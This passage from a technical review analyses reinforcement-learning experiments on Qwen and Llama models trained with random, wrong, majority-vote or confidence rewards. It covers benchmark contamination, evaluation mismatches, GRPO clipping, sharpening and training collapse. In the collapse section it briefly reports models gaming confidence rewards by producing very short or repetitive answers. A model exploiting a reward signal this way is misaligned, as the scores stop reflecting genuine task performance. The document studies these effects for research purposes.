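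| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 46.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 83.6 | 73.6 | 88.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

On SynLogic, about 98% of the initial labels were wrong, so the method would have failed there whether or not the competence hypothesis is true. The gains on Operation are more interesting because both models improved by more than 20 points even though about half of Qwen's labels and a quarter of Llama's were wrong.

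Llama reached 83.6% on Operation with test-time RL, well above the 76.0% it reached after training on SynLogic puzzles with correct rewards. Test-time RL trained the model on the test questions themselves, while the correct rewards were for different tasks. The comparison shows that training on the right kind of question can help more than accurate labels on another kind, at least when most of the model's own votes are right.

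### Learning from mistakes or from successes

Following Zhu and colleagues, Haoze Wu and colleagues ran the training with only wrong rollouts or only correct ones. On MATH-500, Qwen scored 68.7% with only wrong rollouts, 70.3% with only correct ones, and 71.0% with both.

The two versions produced different results on SynLogic. Qwen ended at 1.5% with wrong rollouts and 24.8% with correct ones. Llama fell from 0.8% to zero with wrong rollouts and rose to 13.0% with correct ones.

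This fits the mechanism that Zhu and colleagues describe, in which penalizing an answer mainly raises the probability of alternatives that were already likely. On a mathematics problem, one of those is often the correct answer. On a puzzle that the model solves about once in 70 attempts, nearly all the alternatives are wrong too, so the penalty mostly replaces one mistake with another. Correct rollouts are rare on such a puzzle, but reinforcing one makes a correct solution more likely.

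Penalties also kept Qwen's entropy higher during training, as Zhu and colleagues had found, so the model continued to try varied answers. On logic tasks, this variety came with lower final accuracy. Exploring more doesn't help much if the model rarely finds a correct answer.

### Results that don't fit the classes

Haoze Wu and colleagues class MATH-500 as outside Llama's competence, but several weak signals still improved its score. Entropy minimization added 5.8 points, close to the 6.1 from correct rewards. Majority votes added 5.2, penalties alone 4.4 and test-time RL 8.7. Only one-shot RL and the rewards with no useful information about the answer gave no gain.

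These results also conflict with earlier ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that entropy minimization raised the same Llama model's MATH-500 score by 0.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 11.4. In the later experiment, correct rewards helped so little that the weak signals could hardly do much worse. Because the starting score was low, part of the change may also come from the prompt.

Llama on MATH-500 and Qwen on Operation performed similarly before training. Llama started at 32.5% with a majority-vote accuracy of 46.3%, and Qwen at 27.2% with 46.0%. Yet the team counts MATH-500 as outside Llama's competence and Operation as within Qwen's. Training with random rewards then lowered Llama's score by 5.7 points and raised Qwen's by 26.4. If competence explains these opposite results, the difference in competence must show up in pass@k at larger values of $k$, because neither the starting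 score nor the majority vote would have predicted the results.

The team also classes BBH as weak despite Qwen's high starting score. Most of the weak signals lowered that score, by up to 14.9 points, while correct rewards raised it by 17.5. This is possibly because BBH contains many small tasks of different kinds, and the average doesn't show which ones the model can do. Results for each task could show whether the losses occur on the tasks with the lowest pass@k.

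On Counterfactual, which the team counts as within Qwen's competence, wrong labels lowered the score by 4.4 points and majority votes lowered it by 0.9. With 250 questions, a fall of 4.4 points from 17.2% could be due to chance. But correct rewards added 62.4 points on the same test, so the model had ample room to improve, and neither weak signal raised its score. The prediction that strong competence makes a model robust to bad rewards therefore failed here.

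The opposite failure is the unexpected 8.7-point gain that random rewards gave Qwen on SynLogic. If the test had 10 questions for each of the 27 remaining kinds of puzzle, as Liu and colleagues' validation set does, the model went from about 4 correct answers to 27 or 28. Chance in the choice of questions can't easily explain that, but luck in training might, since Mao and colleagues found very large differences between repeated runs with random rewards. The August 2025 version of *Mirage or Method?* gives one score per condition and no spread across training seeds, so the same objection applies equally to the expected gain on Operation, which came from the same run.

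### The size of Llama's gain

Llama's improvement on Operation is important because it extends the claim beyond Qwen. Random rewards raised its score from 60.4% to 69.2%, or from 151 correct answers to 173. If the two scores came from independent samples of $n = 250$ questions, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.604 \times 0.396}{250} + \frac{0.692 \times 0.308}{250}} \approx 0.043.$$

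The 8.8-point gain is about two standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 17 points. Qwen's 26.4-point gain is about six standard errors.

The calculation overstates the error because both scores come from the same questions, and only questions whose result changed contribute to the error. If 36 answers went from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong, the net gain of 22 would be about $22/\sqrt{50} \approx 3.1$ standard errors. An exact calculation requires the individual answers, because the published scores don't include these two counts.

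The standard error of 4.3 points is also too optimistic because the 250 questions share only 25 rules. A model that misreads a symbol can get all ten questions about that rule wrong, so a net gain of 22 questions could come from two or three rules. If the results of questions about the same rule have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$ and the standard error rises to about 7 points. The correlation is an assumption, but at that value the 8.8-point gain could well be chance.

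The other runs make pure chance a less likely explanation. Wrong labels, format rewards, majority votes, entropy minimization, penalties and the three small training sets all raised Llama's Operation score, by between 6.8 and 13.2 points, so something seems to have moved the score by around 9 points. However, the gain was nearly the same whether the reward was random, wrong or partly right. Every comparison also used the same starting score of 60.4%, so if that score is too low, all the gains are too large.

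Llama's five untrained scores on KOR-Bench are identical to those that Ma and colleagues published for this model in 2024. Haoze Wu and colleagues may have run the same public code and got the same answers, or they may have taken the scores from the earlier paper. If they took the scores, the untrained and trained models may have been tested with different prompts or sampling settings. Llama's results on the other four categories are evidence against a large mismatch, since training with the weak signals left those scores about the same or lower. A mismatch would have to affect Operation in particular, for example through the grading of mathematical expressions.

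### What Qwen could do before training

Qwen's starting score of 27.2% is a bigger concern, because the largest clean gains depend on it. Ma and colleagues tested the same base model with three example questions and answers in the prompt. Haoze Wu and colleagues appear to have measured their starting scores without examples.

| Category | Untrained, no examples, % | Untrained, three examples, % | After random rewards, % | After correct rewards, % |
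|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 27.2 | 24.4 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Counterfactual | 17.2 | 75.6 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| Logic | 8.0 | 34.0 | 6.8 | 46.4 |
| Cipher | 4.8 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 20.4 |
| Puzzle | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 16.8 |

Counterfactual is a clear case of a low starting score. Three examples in the prompt raise the score by 58 points, and training with correct rewards gives a final score only 4 points higher than that. If the questions have four options, the starting score of 17.2% is below what guessing would give, which suggests that the model often failed to give an answer the grader could parse. KOR-Bench requires answers in double square brackets, so the 13.6-point gain from random rewards on this test could easily be an improvement in formatting.

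But formatting can't fully explain the effect of random rewards. Three examples also raise the Logic score from 8.0% to 34.0%, and random rewards recovered none of that gain.

The examples didn't help at all on Operation, perhaps because they encouraged the model to answer immediately instead of working through the problem. Ma and colleagues' results for a larger model are consistent with this explanation. The base version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 38.4% on Operation with three examples, while Alibaba's post-trained version scored 93.2% with no examples. The prompt with examples may therefore also understate what a base model can do on this category, so the lack of improvement doesn't show that the starting score reflects the model's ability.

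The reward for correct formatting raised Operation by 10.0 points, less than half of the gain from random rewards. This reward follows the SynLogic template, which requires the reasoning and the answer to be in separate tags, so it wouldn't necessarily teach the model to use the brackets that KOR-Bench checks for. However, some SynLogic puzzles, including the one about missing digits, do require those brackets, and a model could learn to use them from training on such puzzles with almost any reward.

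### A run that should have changed nothing

Part of the one-shot experiment effectively served as an accidental control. When Haoze Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on the selected logic puzzle, the reward stayed at zero for all 300 steps, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from and the training curves stayed flat.

Yet the results for this run show Qwen at 69.2% on Operation and 38.4% on Counterfactual, which are 42 and 21.2 points above the untrained model. A model that received no training signal appears to have gained more on Operation than models trained with random rewards (which scored 53.6%), majority votes (56.4%) or entropy minimization (67.2%). Only correct rewards on the full training set produced a clearly higher score.

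One explanation is that the team scored the trained models differently from the untrained one, and that Qwen could already get about 69% on Operation with the later set-up. The starting scores give this some support. Qwen's untrained average over the five KOR-Bench categories is 11.6% and its BBH score is 45.2%, and both match the figures in a paper by Liu and colleagues, which has the same senior author. If the team reused those scores, a change in the prompt or sampling between the two evaluations would look like a gain from training.

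The same run scored 8.0% on Logic and 0.8% on Puzzle, exactly as before training, so a different set-up could explain the results only if it helped on some categories and left others unchanged. The reported scores may instead come from a run other than the one with the flat training curves, or something in the training besides the reward may have changed the model. The individual answers would show which of these happened.

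If the unchanged model really scores 69.2% on Operation, random rewards lowered its score by about 16 points, and the main Qwen result in favour of competence without leakage disappears. The comparison between correct and random rewards would still hold, because both trained models were tested after the same number of steps and presumably in the same way. Most of the SynLogic result would also hold, where the untrained model and the run without a signal both scored below 2% and training with correct rewards raised the score to 42.6%.

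### A base model against an instruction-tuned one

Qwen and Llama also differed in their training. Qwen was a base model, while Llama had already learned to follow instructions and present its answers during post-training. Qwen therefore had more to gain from learning these skills during the experiment. This alone could explain why weak signals helped Qwen more on Operation, even if the two models calculate equally well.

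Ma and colleagues measured 55.6% on Operation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's post-trained version of the base model. The base model scored 53.6% after training with random rewards. Random rewards may therefore have done little more than raise the base model to about the level ordinary post-training reaches. That would still count as elicitation, but of a broad habit of answering questions properly rather than a particular mathematical skill.

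The Llama base model scored 14.0% on Operation with three examples, while the Instruct version scored 60.4% with none. The base model therefore has as much room for this kind of gain as Qwen did. Training the Llama base model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with random rewards would separate the effect of model family from that of training stage. If competence is what matters, the Llama base model should improve a great deal on Operation, even though it lacks Qwen's habit of writing code.

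Before running new training, anyone with the trained models could rescore them and the two untrained models using one prompt and one grader. Including the zero-reward run would show how much of the 42 points comes from the evaluation. Random-reward runs with several different seeds would then show whether the remaining gain is larger than the differences between runs, and separate results for each of the 25 Operation rules would show whether it extends beyond a few symbols.

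## Checking whether the training algorithm produces the gain

A random reward is unrelated to the model's answer, so if training with it raises the model's score, something else must cause the gain. One possible cause is the algorithm that turns rewards into updates. Several groups have tested this by disabling parts of GRPO or replacing it, and their results conflict. Gains from majority-vote and confidence rewards need a different explanation, because those rewards depend on what the model writes.

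### Why random rewards should do nothing

Suppose the model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, and the answer receives advantage $A$. Under a random reward, the average update is zero:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla\log\pi(y)] &= \mathbb{E}[A]\cdot\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(y)],\\
\mathbb{E}[A] &= 0,\\
\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(y)] &= \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla\sum_y\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.
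\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because a coin flip is independent of the answer. The second holds because the advantages in a group sum to zero and every rollout has the same chance of being rewarded. The third holds because probabilities add up to 1.

Shao and colleagues point out that when a good model is rewarded at random, its penalized answers are mostly correct, as are its rewarded ones. The correctness of the rewarded answers therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

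An average of zero doesn't mean that the model stays where it is. Each batch still moves it in some random direction, and a single run can end well above or below its starting score. Even the average over many runs needn't be flat, because the score $J$ isn't a linear function of the model's parameters $\theta$. For a small random displacement $\xi$ with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$,

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta+\xi)] \approx J(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma),$$

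where $H$ is the curvature of the score at the starting point. If the score curves upwards in the directions the model tends to move, random steps raise it on average. So the proof rules out a systematic push, but it doesn't rule out every systematic gain.

### How clipping could favour likely answers

The proof also assumes that nothing interferes with the updates, and clipping does. Shao and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts for each of 64 questions, then split these 1,024 rollouts into eight updates of 128. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the rollouts. GRPO therefore tracks a ratio for each token, $R = \pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}}$, and maximizes

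$$\min\big(R\,A,\ \mathrm{clip}(R,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ in these runs. Once a token has moved more than 20% in the direction of its advantage, the gradient for that token becomes zero. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally common and equally large, which gives the following pattern:

| Ratio $R$ | Push if the advantage is positive | Push if the advantage is negative | Average push |
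|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

On average, clipping pushes a token's probability back towards the allowed range when it has moved outside. The range is wider for likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes it back down. The same is true of every token above 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83. But clipping pushes a token that starts at 0.02 back down once it passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore concentrates probability on what the model already tends to do, which helps only if those tendencies produce correct answers.

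They support this with measurements from training on random rewards. With clipping on, the average token probability in the rollouts and the share of answers containing Python code both rose. With clipping off, the average token probability stayed roughly constant.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu and colleagues apply the same argument to memorized answers. They suggest that leaked MATH-500 answers consist of high-probability tokens, like the one at 0.85, whose probability clipping never stops from rising. A typical token in their ten-step arithmetic problems has a probability of about 0.5, so its clipping range is 0.4 to 0.6. Random updates mostly keep it inside that range, where they average to zero.

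However, by the same formula, a token with probability 0.85 also gets no average push unless its probability falls below 0.68. Clipping keeps that probability from falling far but doesn't steadily raise it. The team also says that the required answer format starts out improbable and that the model must learn it before it can retrieve the answers. Clipping holds improbable tokens down, so it can't easily explain how the model learns the format from random rewards.

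### Tests with clipping on and off

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the code, enlarged each update to use all the rollouts, or sampled fewer rollouts so that one update used them all. The last two methods make only one update per set of rollouts, so the ratio is always 1 and clipping never applies. Across several seeds, runs with clipping improved consistently, while runs without it didn't improve on average. But runs with clipping deleted from the code varied enormously, and some reached high scores. The other two methods gave stable results, but they made one-eighth as many updates, so those models also had less opportunity to change.

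In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test four training algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One of them, RLOO, compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j.$$

If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, each correct one gets 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86 and each wrong one gets −2/7 ≈ −0.29. RLOO has no clipping, and its average update equals the true gradient. REBEL, the second algorithm, trains the model so that the change in relative probability between two answers matches the difference in their rewards. The other two were GRPO and PPO. GRPO takes its clipping rule from PPO, which is older.

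With random rewards, RLOO and REBEL left accuracy flat; they raised it only when the rewards were correct. GRPO and PPO could raise or lower accuracy considerably with random rewards, and GRPO improved the model with one seed but made it worse with another. Oertell and colleagues attribute these changes to shortcuts such as clipping and normalization. Dividing by the standard deviation can't bias the average update under random rewards, because the standard deviation depends only on those rewards, so clipping is the likelier source of any bias.

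They also tested GRPO on a two-armed bandit, a problem with two possible actions, which here were equally good. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, did not. Clipping could cause this. For example, if the actions have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, the less likely one can move between 0.12 and 0.18 before clipping pushes it back. Training moves the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and on that scale the upper limit is 0.22 away and the lower one 0.26. A random walk tends to reach the nearer limit first, so clipping pushes the less likely action down more often than up.

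In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues argue that this bias is too small to matter for a language model. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%. They calculated from their training settings that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping.

That ratio compares the sizes of the two parts in a single update, but under random rewards the larger part averages out over many updates. Over $n$ updates, the sum of random steps grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, while a correction that always pointed the same way would grow in proportion to $n$. At a ratio of 17, the two would be equal after $17^2 \approx 290$ updates, and a 300-step run makes at least that many. But the correction won't always point the same way, and the true ratio may be much higher than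 17. The calculation weakens the clipping account but doesn't refute it.

Their experiments are stronger evidence against it. Using the learning rate, group size and clipping limit of Shao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues ran several trials with and without clipping, and got nearly the opposite result:

| Study | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Consistent gains | No gain on average, large differences between runs |
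| Oertell and colleagues | GRPO and PPO rise or fall, depending on the seed | RLOO and REBEL stay flat |
| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy can decline | Accuracy often improves |

Clipping can't be necessary for the gain if the model often improves without it. Chance differences between runs could explain much of the disagreement, since all three groups got very different results from run to run when they trained models on random rewards. Oertell and colleagues' flat results are also inconclusive, because an algorithm that takes smaller steps would produce flat results too. A fair comparison requires checking that each algorithm changed the model by about the same amount.

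Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen family, in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from its stronger model, R1. Without clipping, this model gained 11 points on MATH-500 in the first 100 steps of training on random rewards, going from 65.6% to 76.6%. About 50 steps later, its gradients exploded and most of its accuracy was lost. With clipping, the model also improved, and training remained stable.

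This is evidence against the idea that only Qwen can benefit, but it doesn't clearly show competence without leakage. Chen and colleagues say that both the base Llama model and the teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, though Mingqi Wu and colleagues found only weak signs in the base model. Models trained on R1's solutions also write long answers, so part of the gain may come from finishing more answers within the length limit.

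During random-reward training, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in either case, so lower entropy does not cause the gain. In Chen and colleagues' theory, the average change in entropy without clipping depends on the square of the step size, a second-order effect that the zero-gradient proof leaves out. For a two-armed bandit, entropy falls on average if the more likely action has a probability below 0.824 and rises if that probability is higher.

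Even if clipping explains how the parameters change, the size of the gain still depends on what the model learned earlier. Mao and colleagues showed this by comparing two OLMo 2 checkpoints.

### The reward-misalignment model

Chen and colleagues offer their own explanation of why stronger models gain more from random rewards. They consider a group of $G$ rollouts of which $n_c$ are correct, and add up the centred rewards (each reward minus the group average) of the correct ones. With correct rewards, this sum is

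$$S_{\text{ideal}} = n_c\left(1 - \frac{n_c}{G}\right).$$

They call the shortfall from this ideal the damage, $\Delta$. With coin-flip rewards, its mean and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}.$$

If 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, the ideal signal is 12 × (1 − 12/16) = 3. The expected damage is 12 × 4/16, which is also 3, so the expected net signal is zero. The same happens at every level of ability:

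| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Ideal signal | Expected damage | Expected net signal | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.48 |

The damage is smaller for a stronger model only because correct rewards would also have given it a weaker signal. These formulas include no effect that raises accuracy.

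Chen and colleagues also divide the damage by its source. When more than half of the rollouts are correct, less of the damage comes from groups where rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded correct ones, but the net signal remains zero.

The model better explains why training is steadier for strong models, but still only partly. The standard deviation falls as accuracy moves away from 50% in either direction, so a model with 4 correct rollouts out of 16 should be exactly as steady as one with 12. Chen and colleagues report much smoother curves for models that start near 70% than for those near 50%. If every question had the same success rate, the standard deviation would be 0.92 at 70% and 1.00 at 50%, a difference that seems too small to explain the smoother curves.

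Their other experiments show that the training questions also matter. On past AIME problems, which are harder for it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated without much improvement over 20 passes through the data. The distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, improved steadily in the early passes on the same kind of problem. The competence hypothesis predicts this pattern but doesn't explain what drives the improvement.

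### Majority votes and confidence as sharpening

The zero-gradient proof doesn't apply to majority votes or confidence rewards, because those rewards depend on the answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe their effect as sharpening, which means making the model's preferred answers still more probable. Suppose that the majority answer to a question has probability $p$, and that a penalty of strength $\beta$ limits how far the model can move in one round. The best response to the majority-vote reward is then to change $p$ to

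$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a majority answer that starts at a probability of 0.40 would rise to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93 over three rounds. A real update goes only part of the way. If the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

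Suppose the correct answer to a question has a probability of 0.4 and two wrong answers have 0.3 each. Sharpening then moves pass@1 from 40% towards 100%. If the correct answer has 0.3 and one of the wrong answers has 0.4, sharpening moves pass@1 from 30% towards zero. The starting pass@16 is above 99% in both cases, so it can't be used to predict whether pass@1 will rise or fall. Researchers should also measure how often the most frequent answer is correct if they train on majority votes, or how often the answer with the highest confidence is correct if they train on confidence rewards.

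He and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 MATH-500 problems separately, with a confidence reward. On 22 problems, training only raised the model's confidence in the answer it was already most likely to give. That answer changed from wrong to correct on two problems and from correct to wrong on one.

But sharpening the model's answers to one question can also change its answers to others. The team trained the model, one problem at a time, on six problems for which the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and it learned to solve two other problems. Its answers to those two had also changed from wrong to correct when it trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to improve. In a larger test, the team trained the model on 32 problems for which almost every majority vote was wrong, and accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. The labels can't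 have taught the model correct answers to the training problems, so the improvement must have come from something the problems share, perhaps the answer format or a general way of working.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that looking at one question at a time is misleading, because the model uses the same parameters for every question and each batch combines updates from many of them. On their Qwen3 models, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update caused less than 0.4% of the change in its answers. A wrong label therefore does little harm to the model's answers to that question, and it matters only if the wrong labels in a batch push the model in the same direction.

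They write the majority-vote update as

$$g_{\text{vote}} = (1-s)\,g_{\text{correct}} + e,$$

where $g_{\text{correct}}$ is the update from correct labels, $s$ is the share of it that is lost, and $e$ is the part that points elsewhere. If the errors on different questions are unrelated, $e$ grows with the square root of the batch size while $g_{\text{correct}}$ grows in proportion to it, once the batch is large enough. Errors with a common cause grow as fast as the signal, and larger batches don't remove them.

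Random label errors are the simplest example of this. If each 0/1 reward $r$ flips with probability $q$, its expected value becomes $(1-2q)r + q$. GRPO subtracts the group average, which cancels the constant $q$. With 20% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 60% as large but points in the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of updates to Qwen3-1.7B-Base using the cosine of the angle between them, corrected for sampling noise. A value of 1 means the updates have the same direction, though the corrected estimate can slightly exceed 1.

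| Reward | Rewards that are wrong, % | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4 | 1.011 |
| Flips chosen by answer length | 20.4 | 0.287 |
| Flips chosen by answer length | 31.4 | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 0.997 |

Majority votes also matched the correct direction, within the margin of error, on another Qwen3 model, Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models, so a majority-vote reward can carry nearly the same information as correct answers. A large gain from majority votes is therefore poor evidence that the reward didn't matter. It is much harder to attribute a gain from random rewards to information in the reward.

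The result probably doesn't extend to tasks like SynLogic, where about 98% of the majority labels were wrong. Even if those errors cancelled out, little of the correct update would remain.

When Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, pass@1 on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 points when the reward was based on majority votes and by 26.2 points when it was based on correct answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, but to 84.5% with correct answers. Most of the gain from votes therefore came from the model giving its majority answer more reliably, as sharpening predicts. But of the 66 hardest-level problems with a wrong majority answer at the start, 13 had a correct one after training with votes, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. These training results come from one Qwen model and two runs per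 reward, so they need to be repeated on other models.

### Why the gains can disappear

Gains from these rewards may not last. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the model's majority vote. At first, the model did as well as when it was trained with correct answers. Later, its answers became more consistent but less accurate. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Confidence rewards also failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low average entropy led to repetition.

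The number of training problems made a large difference. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, but training on 512 or more led to collapse. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a more specific explanation. In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, and $z_i$ is the log-odds of one of them on problem $i$. Training on $N$ problems changes it at the rate

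$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the problems share parameters. With three votes per problem, $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which pushes each problem towards its more likely answer. The first term is a problem's own sharpening, which slows down as $N$ grows. The second is the average push on all problems, such as a bias towards one answer, and its strength doesn't depend on $N$. With more problems, a small shared bias has longer to grow before each problem settles on its own answer.

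In Ding's simulations, collapse begins when $\lambda^2 N \ln(F^\star/F_0)$ reaches about 2.6, where $F_0$ is the starting value of $F$ and $F^\star$ is its maximum, about 0.096. If each problem's preferred answer starts at a probability of 0.62, the threshold is about 500 problems for $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 130 for $\lambda = 0.2$. These values of $\lambda$ are illustrative, since nobody has measured the equivalent in a large language model. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. However, predictions based on the network's initial state underestimated how often collapse occurred.

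Wilson and colleagues found that errors cancel within a batch. This is compatible with Ding's account, because the errors may not keep cancelling over a whole run. Over nine steps, Wilson and colleagues found that the errors had a small component in common and built up slightly faster than a random walk.

He and colleagues also propose using the time to collapse to predict how well a model will respond to correct rewards. Across seven models, it predicted the gain on AIME 2024 better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did, using less than a fifth of the compute of full training. However, three of the models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between those two groups. The method also requires a training run with one of the weak signals, so it can't replace measuring competence beforehand.

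### Controls for the algorithm

1. Train the same starting model with random rewards under GRPO with clipping, GRPO without clipping, and RLOO. Repeat each with correct rewards to confirm that the algorithm can improve the model.
2. Keep the questions, rollouts per question and number of updates the same. Report how far each run moved from the starting model, the share of tokens that clipping affected, and the entropy.
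3. Use at least eight seeds per condition and report every run. If final scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of eight runs has a standard error of 5 points. To detect a true 5-point difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 63 runs per condition.
4. Choose the final step in advance. With majority votes or confidence rewards, continue well past the peak and track answer length, repetition and the accuracy of the majority answer.

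If GRPO improves the model only with clipping, and RLOO doesn't improve it even after changing it by the same amount, clipping is the likely cause. If scores rise in some runs and fall in others, with an average change near zero, a published gain from one seed may be luck. If the average score rises under all three algorithms, clipping isn't needed, and the things to check are the starting model and how its answers are scored.

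## Looking inside the model for recall or reasoning

A correct answer looks the same whether the model worked it out or remembered it. Some researchers have therefore studied how training changes the text the model writes before its answer, and the activations that produce that text (the numbers the network computes as it processes each token).

### Reasoning in code

Before any post-training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B puts Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers. It can't run the code, so it writes the output itself. In one example from Shao and colleagues, the problem is to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model writes a short program, gives its output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places, and ends with the exact answer, 3√13.

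Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Under most of the rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. Under random rewards, the share rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. Under correct rewards, it also rose at first, but fell again as the model got better at answering in ordinary language.

The gap between 60.9% and 28.0% doesn't prove that code helps, since the model may use code on easier questions. Even if code does help, using it on 95.6% of questions at the old accuracies would raise the overall score by only 10 points, to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59.5%. Results for individual questions are stronger evidence that it helps. After 150 steps with random rewards, the model had gone from 247 correct answers to 325. On the 142 questions where it switched from words to code, accuracy rose from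 23.9% to 69.0%, which added 64 correct answers out of a net gain of 78. On the 268 questions where it used code both times, accuracy fell by 3.3 points. So most of the gain came from using code more often, and the model didn't get better at using it.

Shao and colleagues then tested whether code causes the improvement. They made untrained models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

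| Model | MATH-500 with the usual prompt, % | With the Python sentence, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | 21.4 | 18.6 |

They also trained models with a reward for any answer that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers, and its score rose at least as much as it had with the prompt. Models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family improved little.

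The prompt's effect may be partly unrelated to code, since even placeholder text raises this model's score. In the reverse experiment, Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from answers with code. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-label reward still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before and its AMC and AIME scores by less. They suggest that spurious rewards can also bring out other useful habits, such as repeating less text. In the conference version, they present code as a case study of a habit that clipping amplifies.

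Code use explains much less in other models. Haoze Wu and colleagues found that, before training, 89.1% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained code.

| Reward | Answers with code after training, % | Change in MATH-500 score, points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 12.4 | +30.2 |
| Wrong labels | 28.1 | +16.2 |
| Random | 94.2 | +16.7 |
| Format | 96.7 | +14.5 |

Wrong labels and random rewards produced almost the same gain, although wrong labels made code rare and random rewards made it slightly more common. Code is the worse method for this model: Shao and colleagues measured 39.9% accuracy with code and 61.5% without, so it makes sense that correct rewards would discourage it. But the random-reward run reached 57.5% accuracy with code in nearly every answer. Even if every answer without code was right, about 55% of those with code must have been right too. The code answers must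 therefore have improved, perhaps because the model finished more of them or formatted them better.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used no code on Operation before or after training with random rewards, yet its score rose by 8.8 points. If that gain is real, it came from something other than code use.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing code also doesn't show whether it is reasoning or recalling answers. Shao and colleagues found that it stays accurate when they change the numbers in a benchmark question, which suggests it learned a method it can apply to new problems. But when they rewrote the same problem as a different story, the model stopped using code. They suspect it saw many solutions with code in pretraining. These could have taught it a method, specific answers or both.

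### Perplexity on leaked and clean tests

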